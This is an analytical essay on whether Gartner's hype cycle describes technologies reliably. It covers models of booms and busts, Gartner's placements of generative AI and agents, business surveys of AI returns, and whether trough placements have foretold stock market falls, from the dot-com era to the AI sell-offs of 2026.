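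Gartner's analysts mostly pick technologies that the industry already talks about, so their charts should contain more booms and busts than a random sample of inventions would. This selection favors the curve, which makes Mullany's negative result more persuasive. The charts also miss some quiet successes, so they probably understate how often a technology succeeds without a slump. The Economist's use of the word "breakthrough" may introduce a similar selection effect, because a breakthrough is much easier to recognize after it has worked.

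Gartner's reluctance to move a technology backward also distorts the record, and the chart's influence on the companies that use it may do the same. According to *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of Pollock and Williams's book, some companies may deliberately target technologies just leaving the trough, which would help produce the recoveries that seem to confirm the curve. The chapter says researchers have not yet established the extent of this effect.

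These problems don't all bias the figures in the same direction, so correcting for them wouldn't obviously show that technologies follow the curve. But they make a fifth, six in ten and one half rough figures, so it would be unwise to base an argument on the difference between 40% and 60%.

### How delay can produce a boom and a bust

Even an unreliable pattern may have a cause, and knowing the cause might help to identify which technologies will follow the pattern. *Hype Cycle Dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2018) seeks to explain the rise and fall of hype without assuming that anyone is foolish. It models the cycle as a queue, in which technology experts submit questions about an innovation to a shared pool. The number of questions in the pool represents how keen potential investors are.

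The rules, slightly simplified, are these:

1. New questions arrive at a steady rate. Every question is enthusiastic when it enters the pool.
2. Experts read the questions at a faster steady rate, always taking the one that has waited longest.
3. A question gathers information while it waits. Once it has waited for a certain critical time, it turns skeptical.
4. If an expert reads a question that is still enthusiastic, a fresh enthusiastic question goes back into the pool.
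5. If the question has turned skeptical, it leaves the pool for good, along with the expert who read it.

Suppose 10 new questions arrive each month, experts can read 100 a month, and a question becomes a skeptical one after waiting two months. At first the waits are short, so every question that experts read goes back into the pool, which grows by 10 a month.

| Month | Questions in the pool | What happens |
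|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The first questions arrive |
| 20 | 200 | New questions now face a wait of two months, long enough to turn skeptical |
| 22 | 220 | Experts reach the first skeptical questions |
| 24.2 | 20 | Experts have removed the last of the skeptical questions |

The pool takes 22 months to fill and just over two months to empty. The delay between months 20 and 22 causes the collapse. By month 20, the questions that will turn skeptical have begun to join the queue, but the pool keeps growing because experts are still working through the older, enthusiastic ones. When experts reach the skeptical questions, they have a long, unbroken run of them to work through.

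The drop from peak to trough equals the critical waiting time multiplied by the reading rate. Here that is two months times 100 questions a month, or 200 questions. If experts took three months to turn skeptical, the boom would last longer and the drop would be 300. Hashemi and colleagues compare the process to a Tantalus cup, which has a siphon inside and holds wine until the level passes the top of the siphon, when nearly all the wine drains out at once.

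The model shows that sensible people can produce a bust just by taking time to digest information, but it is much weaker evidence that real busts happen this way. The model doesn't represent how well the technology works. It assumes that more time uncovers more flaws, so questions become skeptical after a delay, and even a technology with no flaws would collapse. Hashemi and colleagues also use three adjustable quantities to match three features of a hype pattern: the height of the boom, the depth of the bust and the total length, so a good match to past data would prove little.

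They also ask how soon an investor could detect the turn. Their method adds up evidence that growth in the pool has slowed and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches the turn sooner but produces more false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly the natural logarithm of the time between them, minus 1.5, in the model's units of time. Reducing false alarms from one every 100 units to one every 1,000 therefore raises the delay from about 3.1 units to 5.4.

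This trade-off is fairly small, but the unit of time gets longer when the data are noisy or the slowdown is slight. In the example above, the collapse lasts about two months, so an investor who needed three months of data to be confident would detect it only after it was over.

### Fast hopes and slow evidence

Shi and Herniman offer a different explanation, based on the kind of argument people find persuasive. They divide expectations into emotional and logical ones. Emotional expectations take little effort to form and spread quickly, but they come in many incompatible versions and people soon abandon them. Logical expectations require evidence and specific claims, so they spread slowly, but people tend to converge on a few of them and keep them for longer.

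Very early on, there's almost no evidence to reason from, so emotional expectations dominate. Shi and Herniman argue that the positive ones outweigh the negative ones because people tend to take risks when a gain is unlikely, a finding from psychology that they apply to technologies that are still laboratory prototypes. Once real products appear, people have more to lose and become more cautious. Evidence replaces many of the early hopes, and the abandoned hopes create negative feeling because they start to look like failures. Adding the fast curve to the slow one gives a peak followed by a trough.

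Bitcoin is their example of the fast process. They write that it will be years before we clearly understand how Bitcoin mining affects the world's energy use, but people have meanwhile treated the currency as a replacement for national money, a store of value and a new basis for trust. These meanings led to several rounds of excitement and disappointment within about a decade.

If this explanation is right, the share of statements that appeal to evidence should rise as overall expectations fall. A researcher could check this by sorting public statements, much as Alkemade and Suurs did with Dutch fuels. If the share stayed flat through a slump, Shi and Herniman would be wrong about the cause. Their framework also suggests that a technology people can easily test for themselves should have a milder bust, because evidence arrives before hopes have built up much.

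### Where a recovery could come from

A later version of the queue model, *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2021), also describes expectations building up and then collapsing quickly. Neither version explains the plateau of productivity. If the example above continued, the pool would refill from 20 questions and reach 220 again about 22 months after the first peak. That looks more like what Gartner's analysts called a "phoenix" than a technology settling into ordinary use.

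*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation study, produces a recovery by also modeling how the technology develops. Expectations adjust to how well the technology seems to perform, but media attention can amplify them. Greater adoption funds further development, which improves performance, though each improvement gets harder as the technology nears its limits. In preliminary runs, expectations overshoot, and adoption slows for a while after the disappointment, then picks up as the technology improves.

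The depth and timing of the slump depend strongly on how sensitive the media are, how slowly people revise their expectations and how fast developers learn. This fits the variety that van Lente and colleagues found. The modelers haven't yet calibrated the simulation with industry evidence, so it has so far shown that Gartner's story is coherent but not that it's true.

In *Mirage of maturity*, Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) show that social dynamics alone can generate the entire curve of expectations, including the recovery, even if the technology does not mature and no more people adopt it.

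A simple made-up example shows how opinion of a product can follow the hype cycle even if the product never changes. Suppose the product suits 40 companies out of 100. At first all 100 hear the publicity and expect it to help them. Then they try it. The 60 that it doesn't suit complain loudly, and their complaints persuade 20 of the satisfied companies that it has no future. Only 20 companies are still optimistic. After a year or two the unhappy companies lose interest and stop talking about it. The 20 doubters go back to judging by their own experience, and the number of optimists rises to 40 and stays there. Optimism has gone from a peak of 100 to a trough of 20 and then to a plateau of 40.

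So renewed optimism about a technology is poor evidence that it has improved. Direct measures of performance, such as error rates, costs or how many customers renew their contracts, would be better. A collapse in expectations is also poor evidence that a technology is failing, because it may reflect what people are telling each other more than any fault they have found. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a study of an earlier wave of AI, notes that researchers have only sketched how the curve of expectations interacts with the slower curve of adoption, even though that interaction determines the speed and severity of booms and busts.

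A slump can also start in the technology itself, without a change in mood. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models a network of linked technologies, each of which grows until it stalls and may start growing again when the others around it advance. In the model, the network stagnated sooner and at a lower level when technologies grew fast but progress spread slowly between them. Raising the growth rate of just one technology noticeably reduced overall development. If AI slowed for this reason, the first signs would be in what new systems can do, and counts of news articles or searches might not reflect them until later.

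## Where Gartner has placed AI, and what business buyers report

Gartner moved generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, from the top of the peak in 2023 to the trough of disillusionment in 2025. Business surveys partly support that placement, because many companies have gained less financially from AI than they wanted. But companies use AI far more widely than they would in the trough as Gartner originally described it, and most plan to spend more on it.

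### Gartner's placements since 2023

Generative AI was at the top of the curve on Gartner's 2023 AI chart. A year later it had fallen to the edge of the trough, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). By 2025 it was in the trough, as BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reports. Gartner estimated that the average company had spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, yet fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results.

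Gartner's public summary of the 2026 AI chart gives no position for generative AI as a whole. Gartner also makes a chart just for generative AI. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, reports that none of the 30 technologies Gartner assessed for the 2026 edition had reached the plateau. Generative AI is therefore probably still in the trough or on the slope.

By contrast, Gartner (2025) put AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with some independence, at the peak in August 2025. In April 2026 it published its first chart for agents alone, and Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* again puts agentic AI at the peak.

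Most of these agents run on generative models, so the same product from OpenAI or Anthropic can be in the trough under one name and at the peak under another, and the lab earns revenue from both uses. Anyone who says "AI" has passed its peak has to specify which dot on Gartner's curve they mean, and no single dot corresponds to an AI company's business.

Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* describes "continued, steady investment in and adoption of AI" in the year of the trough placement, so Gartner didn't treat the trough as a fall in investment. In a talk on the AI chart, a Gartner speaker described the trough as the stage where companies work out how to make a technology useful, not a "dark, dangerous place."

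### Cloud AI services went backward

Cloud AI services are AI tools that a company rents over the internet instead of running on its own computers. Gartner placed them on the slope of enlightenment in 2023 and at the bottom of the trough in 2024. It explained that many new generative AI services had come to market, and vendors and users had run into problems with capacity, reliability, frequent model updates and changing costs. Gartner added that these might only be "growing pains". In 2025 cloud AI services disappeared from the chart. BigDATAwire takes this to mean that they had become too ordinary to count as cutting-edge. If so, they went from the bottom of the trough to everyday use in a year.

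The explanation most favorable to the hype cycle is that the label came to cover different products. The older services were fairly mature, then many immature ones arrived under the same label, and Gartner moved the label on the chart to match, so no technology went backward. But if so, a position on the chart forecasts what happens next only as long as the label covers the same products, and AI products change unusually fast.

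Gartner may also have placed the services too far along in 2023, or buyers may have lost confidence in something they had begun to trust. A loss of confidence would be hard to reconcile with a model of stages. Products don't usually go from their third generation back to their first, so a technology should pass through a stage defined by maturity only once. But expectations can fall at any time. If the dots on the chart follow expectations, a technology that has climbed out of the trough can drop back into it, and its position is a less reliable guide to where it will go next. A client who relied on the 2023 chart would have expected cloud AI services to reach the plateau next.

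### Does the trough placement fit the 2003 markers?

In Gartner's 2003 guide, Linden and Fenn put adoption in the trough at under 5% of a technology's target audience. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million in August 2025, the month Gartner placed generative AI in the trough. That was more than 8% of the world's population, so adoption would have been above 5% even if the target audience had been everyone. More than a billion people now use AI.

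The mismatch is larger among people at work. Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,986 employees in July 2025, and 62% said AI had saved them time. In September 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that 93% of audit leaders polled in a webinar said their departments made some use of AI. People who attend Gartner webinars may be keener on technology than their colleagues, but the true figure would have to be almost 20 times lower to reach 5%.

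Agents don't fit their position at the peak either. Linden and Fenn expected almost no adoption at that point, but Gartner reports that 17% of organizations have deployed agents, which would put them on the slope. Another 42% plan to deploy agents within 12 months and 22% in the year after that, according to *5 hard truths from the first-ever Agentic AI Hype Cycle*, a blog post by the software vendor Tray.ai. If all of them did, adoption would reach 81%, far above the 30% at which the plateau begins. Plans like these usually slip, but if only a quarter of those companies followed through, agents would still reach the start of the plateau within about two years.

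A defender of the placement could reply that the chart tracks proven business value, not use. The current notes printed with Gartner's *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026) partly support this reply, because the horizontal axis relates expectations to an innovation's "proven value". Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots for recipes and homework help, but this doesn't prove that a bank can make money with them.

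The reply is reasonable, but it removes the clearest test of a placement. Anyone can check an adoption figure against 5%, but Gartner sets no threshold for proven value in its notes. The reply also weakens the link between the chart and the stock market. An AI lab gets paid when customers use its models, whether or not they can show a benefit. A lack of proven value reduces the lab's revenue only if customers respond by using less AI or insisting on lower prices.

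### What buyers say they have gained

Surveys of AI's benefits put the share of successful companies between 3% and 44%, and much of the difference comes from how they define success. Gibson (2026) covers the Gartner figures in three articles, *Businesses still battle to scale AI*, *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* and *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI*. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) reports the result from PwC, an accounting firm. Blake's *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds* (2026) reports the result from McKinsey, a consulting firm. The table also includes a well-known 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab.

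| Survey | Who answered | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NANDA, first half of 2025 | Interviewees at 52 organizations and 153 senior leaders | A task-specific AI tool with a marked effect on productivity or profit | 5% |
| PwC, January 2026 | 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries | Lower costs or higher revenue | At most 44% |
| Gartner, January to April 2026 | 1,303 people at organizations with revenue of $50 million or more | AI scaled across several business units, or an "AI-first" approach | 22% |
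| Gartner, May to July 2026 | 2,002 chief information officers (CIOs) and other technology executives | "Significant or transformational" value | 13% |
| McKinsey, August 2026 | Respondents to its yearly AI survey | A positive effect on operating profit | 37% |
| Gartner, October 2026 | No sample given | The desired cost savings, from productivity alone | 3% |

The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail comes from the NANDA report *The GenAI Divide*. TechSpot words it as 95% of AI implementations not increasing profits. The report's summary describes the other 5% as a share of pilots, which is misleading, because in the report's breakdown it is a share of all the organizations studied, including those that never ran a pilot. About 60% had looked into task-specific AI tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had one that worked by the report's standard, so a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot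 succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had put one into use, a success rate of 80%.

A quarter is still a low success rate, and it rests on a small sample. NANDA recruited its survey respondents at conferences and relied on what they and the interviewees said about results, without auditing accounts. It also had an interest in the outcome, because it develops infrastructure for AI agents and the report recommends tools that remember and learn, which agents are supposed to do.

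Gartner's 22% figure counts companies by how widely they use AI, not by how much they gain from it. It would exclude a company that automated only its call center, even at a large profit, but could include one that lost money giving every department a chatbot. About 11% of respondents didn't know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025, so they could hardly have known whether the spending was profitable.

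The same survey shows a much better result for "high performers", who reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. But Gartner defines high performers partly by whether they drop initiatives that do badly, which raises the success rate of the rest. The 81% is therefore a poor guide to what a typical buyer could achieve. Gross (2026), in *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully*, reports that nearly three-quarters of senior executives have scaled fewer than a quarter of their pilots, which is closer to the NANDA result.

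The 13% leaves out every company that got a moderate benefit. In the same survey, Gartner put the chance that any one AI use case succeeds at one in five. Gartner (2025) gave the same rate for AI initiatives in October 2025. Companies now try many more projects, so a constant rate means more successes as well as more failures. A company that went from 10 projects to 30 would have six successes instead of two. Even so, a flat rate is disappointing after a year in which the models improved so much. Either the main obstacle lies inside the companies, or they have moved on to harder tasks as the models got better.

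The 3% figure deserves the least weight. Kelly (2026), in *'Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point'*, reports that Gartner defined success as achieving "desired cost savings" through productivity gains. Other outlets broadened this to productivity and savings goals, as in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026). By Gartner's definition, a company that hoped to cut costs by 20% and managed 10% has failed, and so has one that used AI to win new customers instead. Gibson gives sample sizes for two related Gartner findings but not for this one. Gartner also presented the figure at a conference for heads of personnel, who are potential buyers of its advice on redesigning jobs around AI.

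### Why saved time doesn't become saved money

It's still plausible that savings are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who cost $100,000 each, and it pays $1 million for AI tools that save everyone 5% of their working time. The time saved equals the work of 50 employees, who cost $5 million. If nobody leaves and the company produces no more than before, its costs rise by $1 million, even though every employee can truthfully report a benefit. To gain $4 million overall, it has to employ 50 fewer people or use the time to earn at least $5 million more.

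Gartner's surveys suggest that much of the time goes to neither. In a survey of 1,865 employees in the second quarter of 2026, employees put only 21% of the time AI freed into more innovative work. In the example, that is equivalent to about 10 of the 50 employees. Blake describes a similar case in healthcare, where clinical staff halved their documentation time but their employers left patient targets unchanged. This probably explains much of the gap in McKinsey's results, in which 80% of respondents reported personal productivity gains but only 37% reported an effect on profit.

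More employees may also be saving time with AI. In the July 2025 survey, 62% of employees said AI had saved them time. In the first quarter of 2026, only 19% reported no time savings, according to HCAMag's *Employers warned*. Gartner may have worded the questions differently, so the comparison is rough. Employees also tend to misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI.

### Are buyers disappointed?

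Most of these surveys measure AI's benefits, but disillusionment depends on how far those benefits fall short of expectations. That gap seems to exist in boardrooms. Gartner found that about three-quarters of board members expect AI to deliver productivity and cost savings, which few companies have achieved on the scale they wanted. The Gartner release *Gartner Says 44% of CEOs Struggle to Demonstrate AI Financial Returns* (October 2026) describes difficulty in showing those returns to stakeholders, which is a weaker complaint than having no returns.

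Blake reports that in a 2026 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, 48% of senior executives called AI adoption a "massive disappointment", and only 29% of organizations saw a significant return from generative AI. Writer benefits if companies believe their current tools are failing them, so its figures may overstate the disappointment. But together with the PwC and McKinsey results, they strongly suggest that buyer disillusionment is more than a media story. A large share of companies, quite possibly most, have yet to see AI improve their profits.

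### The forecast of cancelled agent projects

Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. It first made this forecast in June 2025 and repeated it in October 2026. The forecast can't be checked from Gartner's summary, which doesn't list the projects that existed on a given date or say whether shrinking or renaming a project, as companies often do, counts as cancelling it.

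A 40% cancellation rate is also low compared with Gartner's other numbers. If only one in five AI use cases succeeds and agents do no better, 80% of agent projects will fall short, so companies that cancelled 40% would be continuing half of their unsuccessful ones. Gartner advises companies to cancel more. CIOs with rules for stopping a weak pilot were 2.3 times more likely to be among those Gartner calls "vanguards", who deliver better business results and whose chief executives see high value in AI. Only 31% of CIOs had such rules, and 17% had them for projects already in production. Well-run companies probably do many things right, so the rules may not explain the difference.

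Some of the cancelled projects won't have involved real agents. Gartner calls the relabelling of older automation software as AI agents "agent washing", and cancelling such a project is weak evidence about agents themselves.

Cancelling projects does not necessarily reduce spending, because projects vary so much in size. Suppose a company runs 10 agent pilots at $100,000 each, cancels four, and expands one of the others into a $1 million company-wide project. Its spending rises from $1 million to $1.5 million even though it cancelled 40% of its projects. Spending would fall if companies cancelled their largest projects or stopped starting new ones.

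The share of companies that have deployed agents is probably higher now than the 17% reported in the 2026 edition of Gartner's CIO survey. Gartner collected the answers for the 2027 edition between May and July 2026, so the 17% most likely dates from the middle of 2025. However, Gartner notes that most deployments are narrow, and a company with one small agent may count the same as a company with thousands.

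### Buyers keep spending

Disappointment has not made buyers cut back so far. In Gartner's survey from early 2026, 85% of the leaders of business functions planned to spend more on AI that year, after spending an average of 12% of their budgets on it in 2025. In October, Gartner said that 38% of companies were over budget on AI. Many AI tools charge by use, so some of these companies presumably went over because employees used AI more than planned and others because of waste, but the supplier gets the revenue in both cases.

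Total AI spending is growing even faster, but it's weaker evidence about buyers. *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* (Kitson, 2026) reports a forecast of $2.7 trillion for the year. This total includes chips, servers and networking equipment, much of which hyperscalers buy because they expect demand from businesses later, so it would be circular to count it as proof that businesses are satisfied.

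Businesses may have good reasons to keep paying for AI without a measured return. Some benefits, such as better decisions or happier employees, are hard to measure, and a company may accept a few years of losses to learn how to use a technology it expects to need. Other businesses may be paying mainly because their competitors are. They could cut that spending quickly in a bad year, since they would have no return to justify it.

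In Gartner's mid-2026 survey, 58% of CIOs said they faced more pressure to reduce costs with AI, while 51% expected AI to raise the total cost of their technology. Blake reports that boards increasingly tie AI funding to measured returns. If boards enforce this, the many companies that can't measure their returns may have to cut AI spending even where it is helping them.

Gartner put the success rate at one in five in both 2025 and 2026, and spending still rose. A drop in the share of companies planning to spend more would therefore be a better warning for AI suppliers than another low success rate.

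## Does the trough of disillusionment foretell a market fall?

Gartner's chart doesn't forecast share prices, and it has a poor record as an informal warning of market falls. Technology shares crashed soon after a 1999 Gartner chart showed e-business heading for a slump, but technology shares rose by about a quarter in the year after Gartner put generative AI at the peak. AI shares have fallen heavily since October 2026, and most of the reported triggers concern financing, interest rates and politics rather than disappointed customers.

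### What a market forecast has to state

A market forecast can be checked only if it specifies which price will fall, by how much, and by when. An example is "The Nasdaq Composite will close at least 20% below its October 2026 record before the end of 2027." (The Nasdaq Composite is an index of the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, which technology companies dominate.) "Generative AI is in the trough of disillusionment" doesn't specify a price, the size of a fall, or a date.

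Gartner's line represents a technology, not a share or an index. The depth of the trough has no unit, and each technology has its own scale, so equal drops on two charts could represent very different losses of enthusiasm, let alone money. The whole curve can take from two years to two decades. Gartner estimates how long each technology will take to reach the plateau of productivity, at the end of the recovery, but an investor can't use that estimate to date the start of the fall.

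The missing deadline is probably the biggest problem, because corrections are common. Suppose a share index has a 40% chance of a correction in any year. The chance of at least one in *n* years is then 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 78% over three years and 92% over five. Someone who predicts that AI's trough will "eventually" bring a correction will almost certainly see one, even if the hype cycle has nothing to do with it. To show that the chart helps predict corrections, its defenders would need evidence that markets fall more often after Gartner places a technology at the peak than at other times.

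### The 1999 e-business chart

The best evidence for the hype cycle as a market forecast is a chart of e-business that Alexander Drobik, a Gartner vice president, presented in 1999. According to CIO Wiki's description of Gartner's method, the chart "accurately predicted the dot-com bust of 2001". The same description says that most hype cycles are snapshots of many technologies at one moment, while a chart of a single topic can be useful for prediction, and it gives only Drobik's chart as an example.

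E-Commerce Times' *Years of E-Commerce Boom Or Multi-Year Slump* reported at the time on Gartner's forecast for 1998 to 2008. Gartner expected e-business to peak in 2000, plunge quickly, stay in a slump from 2001 through 2004, and then recover slowly. The table compares this forecast with the Nasdaq Composite.

| Date | Gartner's forecast for e-business | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | Climbing to the peak | 4,069 |
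| March 10, 2000 | Peak year | 5,049 (record close) |
| End of 2000 | Peak year, with a plunge to follow | 2,471 |
| End of 2001 | Slump | 1,950 |
| October 9, 2002 | Slump | 1,114 (lowest close) |
| End of 2004 | End of the slump | 2,175 |

Drobik got the year of the peak right, and the order of events too. This deserves credit, since Gartner published the dates in advance.

As a guide to share prices, though, the chart was late at both turns. By the end of 2000, before the forecast slump began, the Nasdaq had already fallen 51% from its record, about two-thirds of its eventual 78% loss. After bottoming out in October 2002, it nearly doubled by the end of 2004, while Gartner's forecast still placed e-business in the slump. An investor who sold at the start of the forecast slump and bought back at the end would have avoided a net fall of only 12%.

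Investors try to anticipate changes in business, so share prices should usually turn before business does. Even a perfect forecast of when buyers of the technology will be disappointed would therefore give the wrong dates for trading shares.

Gartner was predicting the results of business projects, not share prices. It expected 75% of the projects to miss their objectives because of flaws in planning. It thought that both traditional companies and dot-coms would be disillusioned as their attempts failed, and that businesses combining shops with websites would do best afterward. The columnist at E-Commerce Times treated the stock market as a separate question, writing that a Nasdaq bust "may or may not be on the way". Customers kept using the technology, and American online retail sales more than doubled between 2000 and 2004.

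The same columnist liked the curve but dated the cycle from 1992 to 2002. In that version, early services such as CompuServe and Prodigy had already suffered the slump, and e-commerce was rebuilding. A reader who accepted this would have bought just before the crash. The same curve could therefore support opposite advice, and the forecast succeeded because Drobik correctly judged where e-business stood in 1999.

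Others predicted trouble without using the chart. George Day, a marketing professor, was publicly predicting an e-commerce shakeout in November 1999, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *new economy or old economy a shakeout is a shakeout*. Day had studied dozens of earlier shakeouts, from railroads to personal computers, but didn't foresee how quickly this one would come. *Shakeouts in the new economy*, which Day wrote with the consultant Adam Fein, describes the shakeout among online business exchanges as well underway by April 2000. It estimates that their whole boom and bust would last about five years, compared with the ten Gartner had allowed for e-business. Dot-com share prices collapsed that April, but Thomas Gerrity, a former dean of Wharton, told Wharton Magazine that the shakeout had started earlier.

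In its next forecast on the subject, in April 2000, Gartner predicted that 95% to 98% of dot-com companies would fail within two years, according to Peek, a columnist for Information Today. But roughly half of them were still operating in 2004. People have mostly forgotten this forecast, and Mullany thought this sort of selective memory made the hype cycle look better than it is.

One success among many charts is also weaker evidence than it seems. As an invented example, suppose Gartner had drawn 20 single-topic charts with dated slumps, and each had a 5% chance of coinciding with a crash by luck. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and people would remember that one. A proper test would count both hits and misses across all such charts. Mullany's unfavorable review of the emerging-technology charts comes closest to such a test.

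### When disappointed buyers ruined AI companies

AI had an earlier bust that fits the hype cycle better than the dot-com crash does. In the early 1980s, large companies got excited about expert systems, the rule-based programs that Linden and Fenn later listed as a niche technology. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies set up AI groups, hoping for similar results.

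Many of them bought Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. The startups Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. specialized in them, and Xerox and Texas Instruments sold them too. A machine could cost as much as $100,000.

Expert systems turned out expensive to maintain. Programmers had to add or rewrite rules whenever the business changed, and with thousands of rules it became hard to predict how a new one would affect the others. The programs also failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. Buyers lost enthusiasm, and the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI funding in the late 1980s.

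The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics shrank for several years before filing for bankruptcy in 1993. Companies that sold software for building expert systems rewrote it for ordinary computers, and many merged or disappeared.

The collapse of the Lisp machine market is the clearest case of buyer disillusionment ruining AI suppliers, but disappointment wasn't the only cause. By 1987, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp well at a much lower price, so even customers who were delighted with their expert systems had good reason to stop buying Lisp machines. It's hard to say how much each cause contributed, but the machines probably would have lost their market even if every expert system had worked.

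The bust also had little effect on the wider stock market. The S&P 500 lost about 20% on October 19, 1987, but not because of AI, and by the end of 1989 it was 46% higher than at the end of 1986. The AI suppliers were too small to move the market. Symbolics had sales of roughly $100 million a year at its height. A similar collapse today would do far more damage because AI companies now make up so much of the index.

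The later recovery of AI did not help the original shareholders either, because it came from different techniques, mainly neural networks, and from different companies. A technology can go through the trough and reach the plateau while the shares of its first suppliers become worthless, so the recovery in Gartner's curve is little reassurance to anyone who owns shares in an AI company today.

Gartner drew its first hype cycle in 1995, so the cycle can't have predicted what happened in the 1980s. But that decade shows that suppliers can fail when buyers are disappointed.

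### Share prices after each placement of generative AI

The boom since 2022 allows a more direct test, because Gartner was publishing where generative AI stood on the hype cycle as the boom unfolded. Gartner issued its AI charts in the summer, so the table starts from the end of August each year.

| Year | Gartner's placement of generative AI | Nasdaq at end of August | Change afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
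| 2023 | Top of the peak | 14,035 | Up 26% in a year |
| 2024 | Edge of the trough | 17,714 | Up 21% in a year |
| 2025 | In the trough | 21,456 | Up 13% by December 4, 2026 |

The last figure includes the recent fall. The Nasdaq closed at a record of about 27,600 on October 6, 2026, 29% above its level at the end of August 2025. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports a close of 24,186.78 on December 4, about 12% below that record.

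An investor who sold because of the 2023 placement has done badly so far. The Nasdaq would have to fall another 42% from its December 4 close to return to its level at the end of August 2023. If the investor had kept the money in cash earning 4.5% a year, a further fall of about a third would be enough to match the return from not selling.

Chip shares, which depend much more on AI spending than the Nasdaq as a whole does, have also risen since Gartner put generative AI in the trough. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, the usual measure of American-listed chip shares, gained 32% between the end of 2025 and December 4, 2026, despite losing more than a third of its value after June.

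This is a weak test, because three placements of one technology during one long boom are not much better than a single observation, and a crash next year would change the result. Stringham compares asking whether AI is overvalued today with asking the same about the internet in 1996, when some parts were wildly overvalued and others undervalued. The Nasdaq ended 1996 at 1,291, almost quadrupled, and then fell to 1,114 in October 2002. Someone who sold at the end of 1996 looked wrong for more than five years before looking right. The 2023 placement could still turn out the same way, but a signal that may be several years early isn't much use for deciding when to sell.

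### What set off the earlier AI sell-offs

Share prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to a trough, and different causes should have different effects. If customers are disappointed, AI companies' revenue should weaken. Trouble with financing should hurt heavy borrowers more than companies with plenty of cash, and raise the cost of insuring the borrowers' debt. Higher interest rates should lower share prices across the market as bond yields rise, and a political threat should hurt the businesses that new rules would restrict. Several causes often act at once, and reporters' explanations of a day's trading are partly guesswork, so the last column of this table is a judgment.

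| Dates | Size of the fall | Reported trigger | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | Nvidia 17%, Nasdaq 3% | DeepSeek's cheap model | Fear that AI would need fewer chips |
| August 13–21, 2025 | Nasdaq 3% | The NANDA report and talk of a bubble | Doubts about buyers' results |
| October 29 – November 20, 2025 | Nasdaq 8% | High prices, borrowing for data centers, doubts about a rate cut | Financing and interest rates |
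| Early February 2026 | Sharp falls in software shares | New Anthropic tools for office work | Fear that AI would replace software |
| October 6–16, 2026 | Chip index 16% | Higher interest rates and neoclouds' debt | Financing and interest rates |
| November 5, 2026 | Nasdaq 5.5%, chip index 12% | The American midterm elections | Politics, then financing |
| December 4, 2026 | Nasdaq 2.4%, chip index 6.4% | OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's late filing | Doubts about demand |

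DeepSeek's model was good news for companies that buy AI, since they could expect similar results for less money. It worried chip investors, much as cheap workstations should have worried investors in Lisp machines. The February 2026 fall in software shares resembles a trough of disillusionment even less. Investors sold because they thought AI might work well enough to hurt companies that sell conventional software.

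The fall in August 2025 fits the hype cycle best. It came the month Gartner put generative AI in the trough. The NANDA report on companies' failure to profit from AI was circulating, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told reporters that investors were overexcited. But the Nasdaq lost less than 3%, and it regained about two-thirds of that on August 22, when Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, hinted at lower interest rates. If widespread bad news about buyers' results with AI moved the market so little, investors had either already expected it or didn't think it would reduce AI companies' profits much.

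In November 2025 the Nasdaq fell despite good news about demand. Nvidia reported strong results on November 19, and the index dropped by more than 2% the next day. Investors were more worried about how companies would pay for their data centers and whether the Federal Reserve would cut rates in December. By the end of the year the index was within about 3% of its record.

### The fall of autumn 2026

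Chip shares reached their record on June 22, 2026, several months before the Nasdaq did. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the PHLX index then lost 20.6% in July. The index recovered much of that loss by early October. Large falls in chip shares are fairly common, and the size of a fall isn't enough to identify its cause.

The next slide started the day after the Nasdaq's record. According to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026), the chip index fell for eight sessions in a row, from 13,217.82 on October 6 to 11,137.29 on October 16. The S&P 500 lost only 1.6% between October 6 and October 19. If higher interest rates had hurt chip stocks simply by raising the return investors require on all shares, the S&P 500 would probably have fallen further. Higher rates more likely hurt chip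 stocks by making it harder for neoclouds and other indebted companies to keep building.

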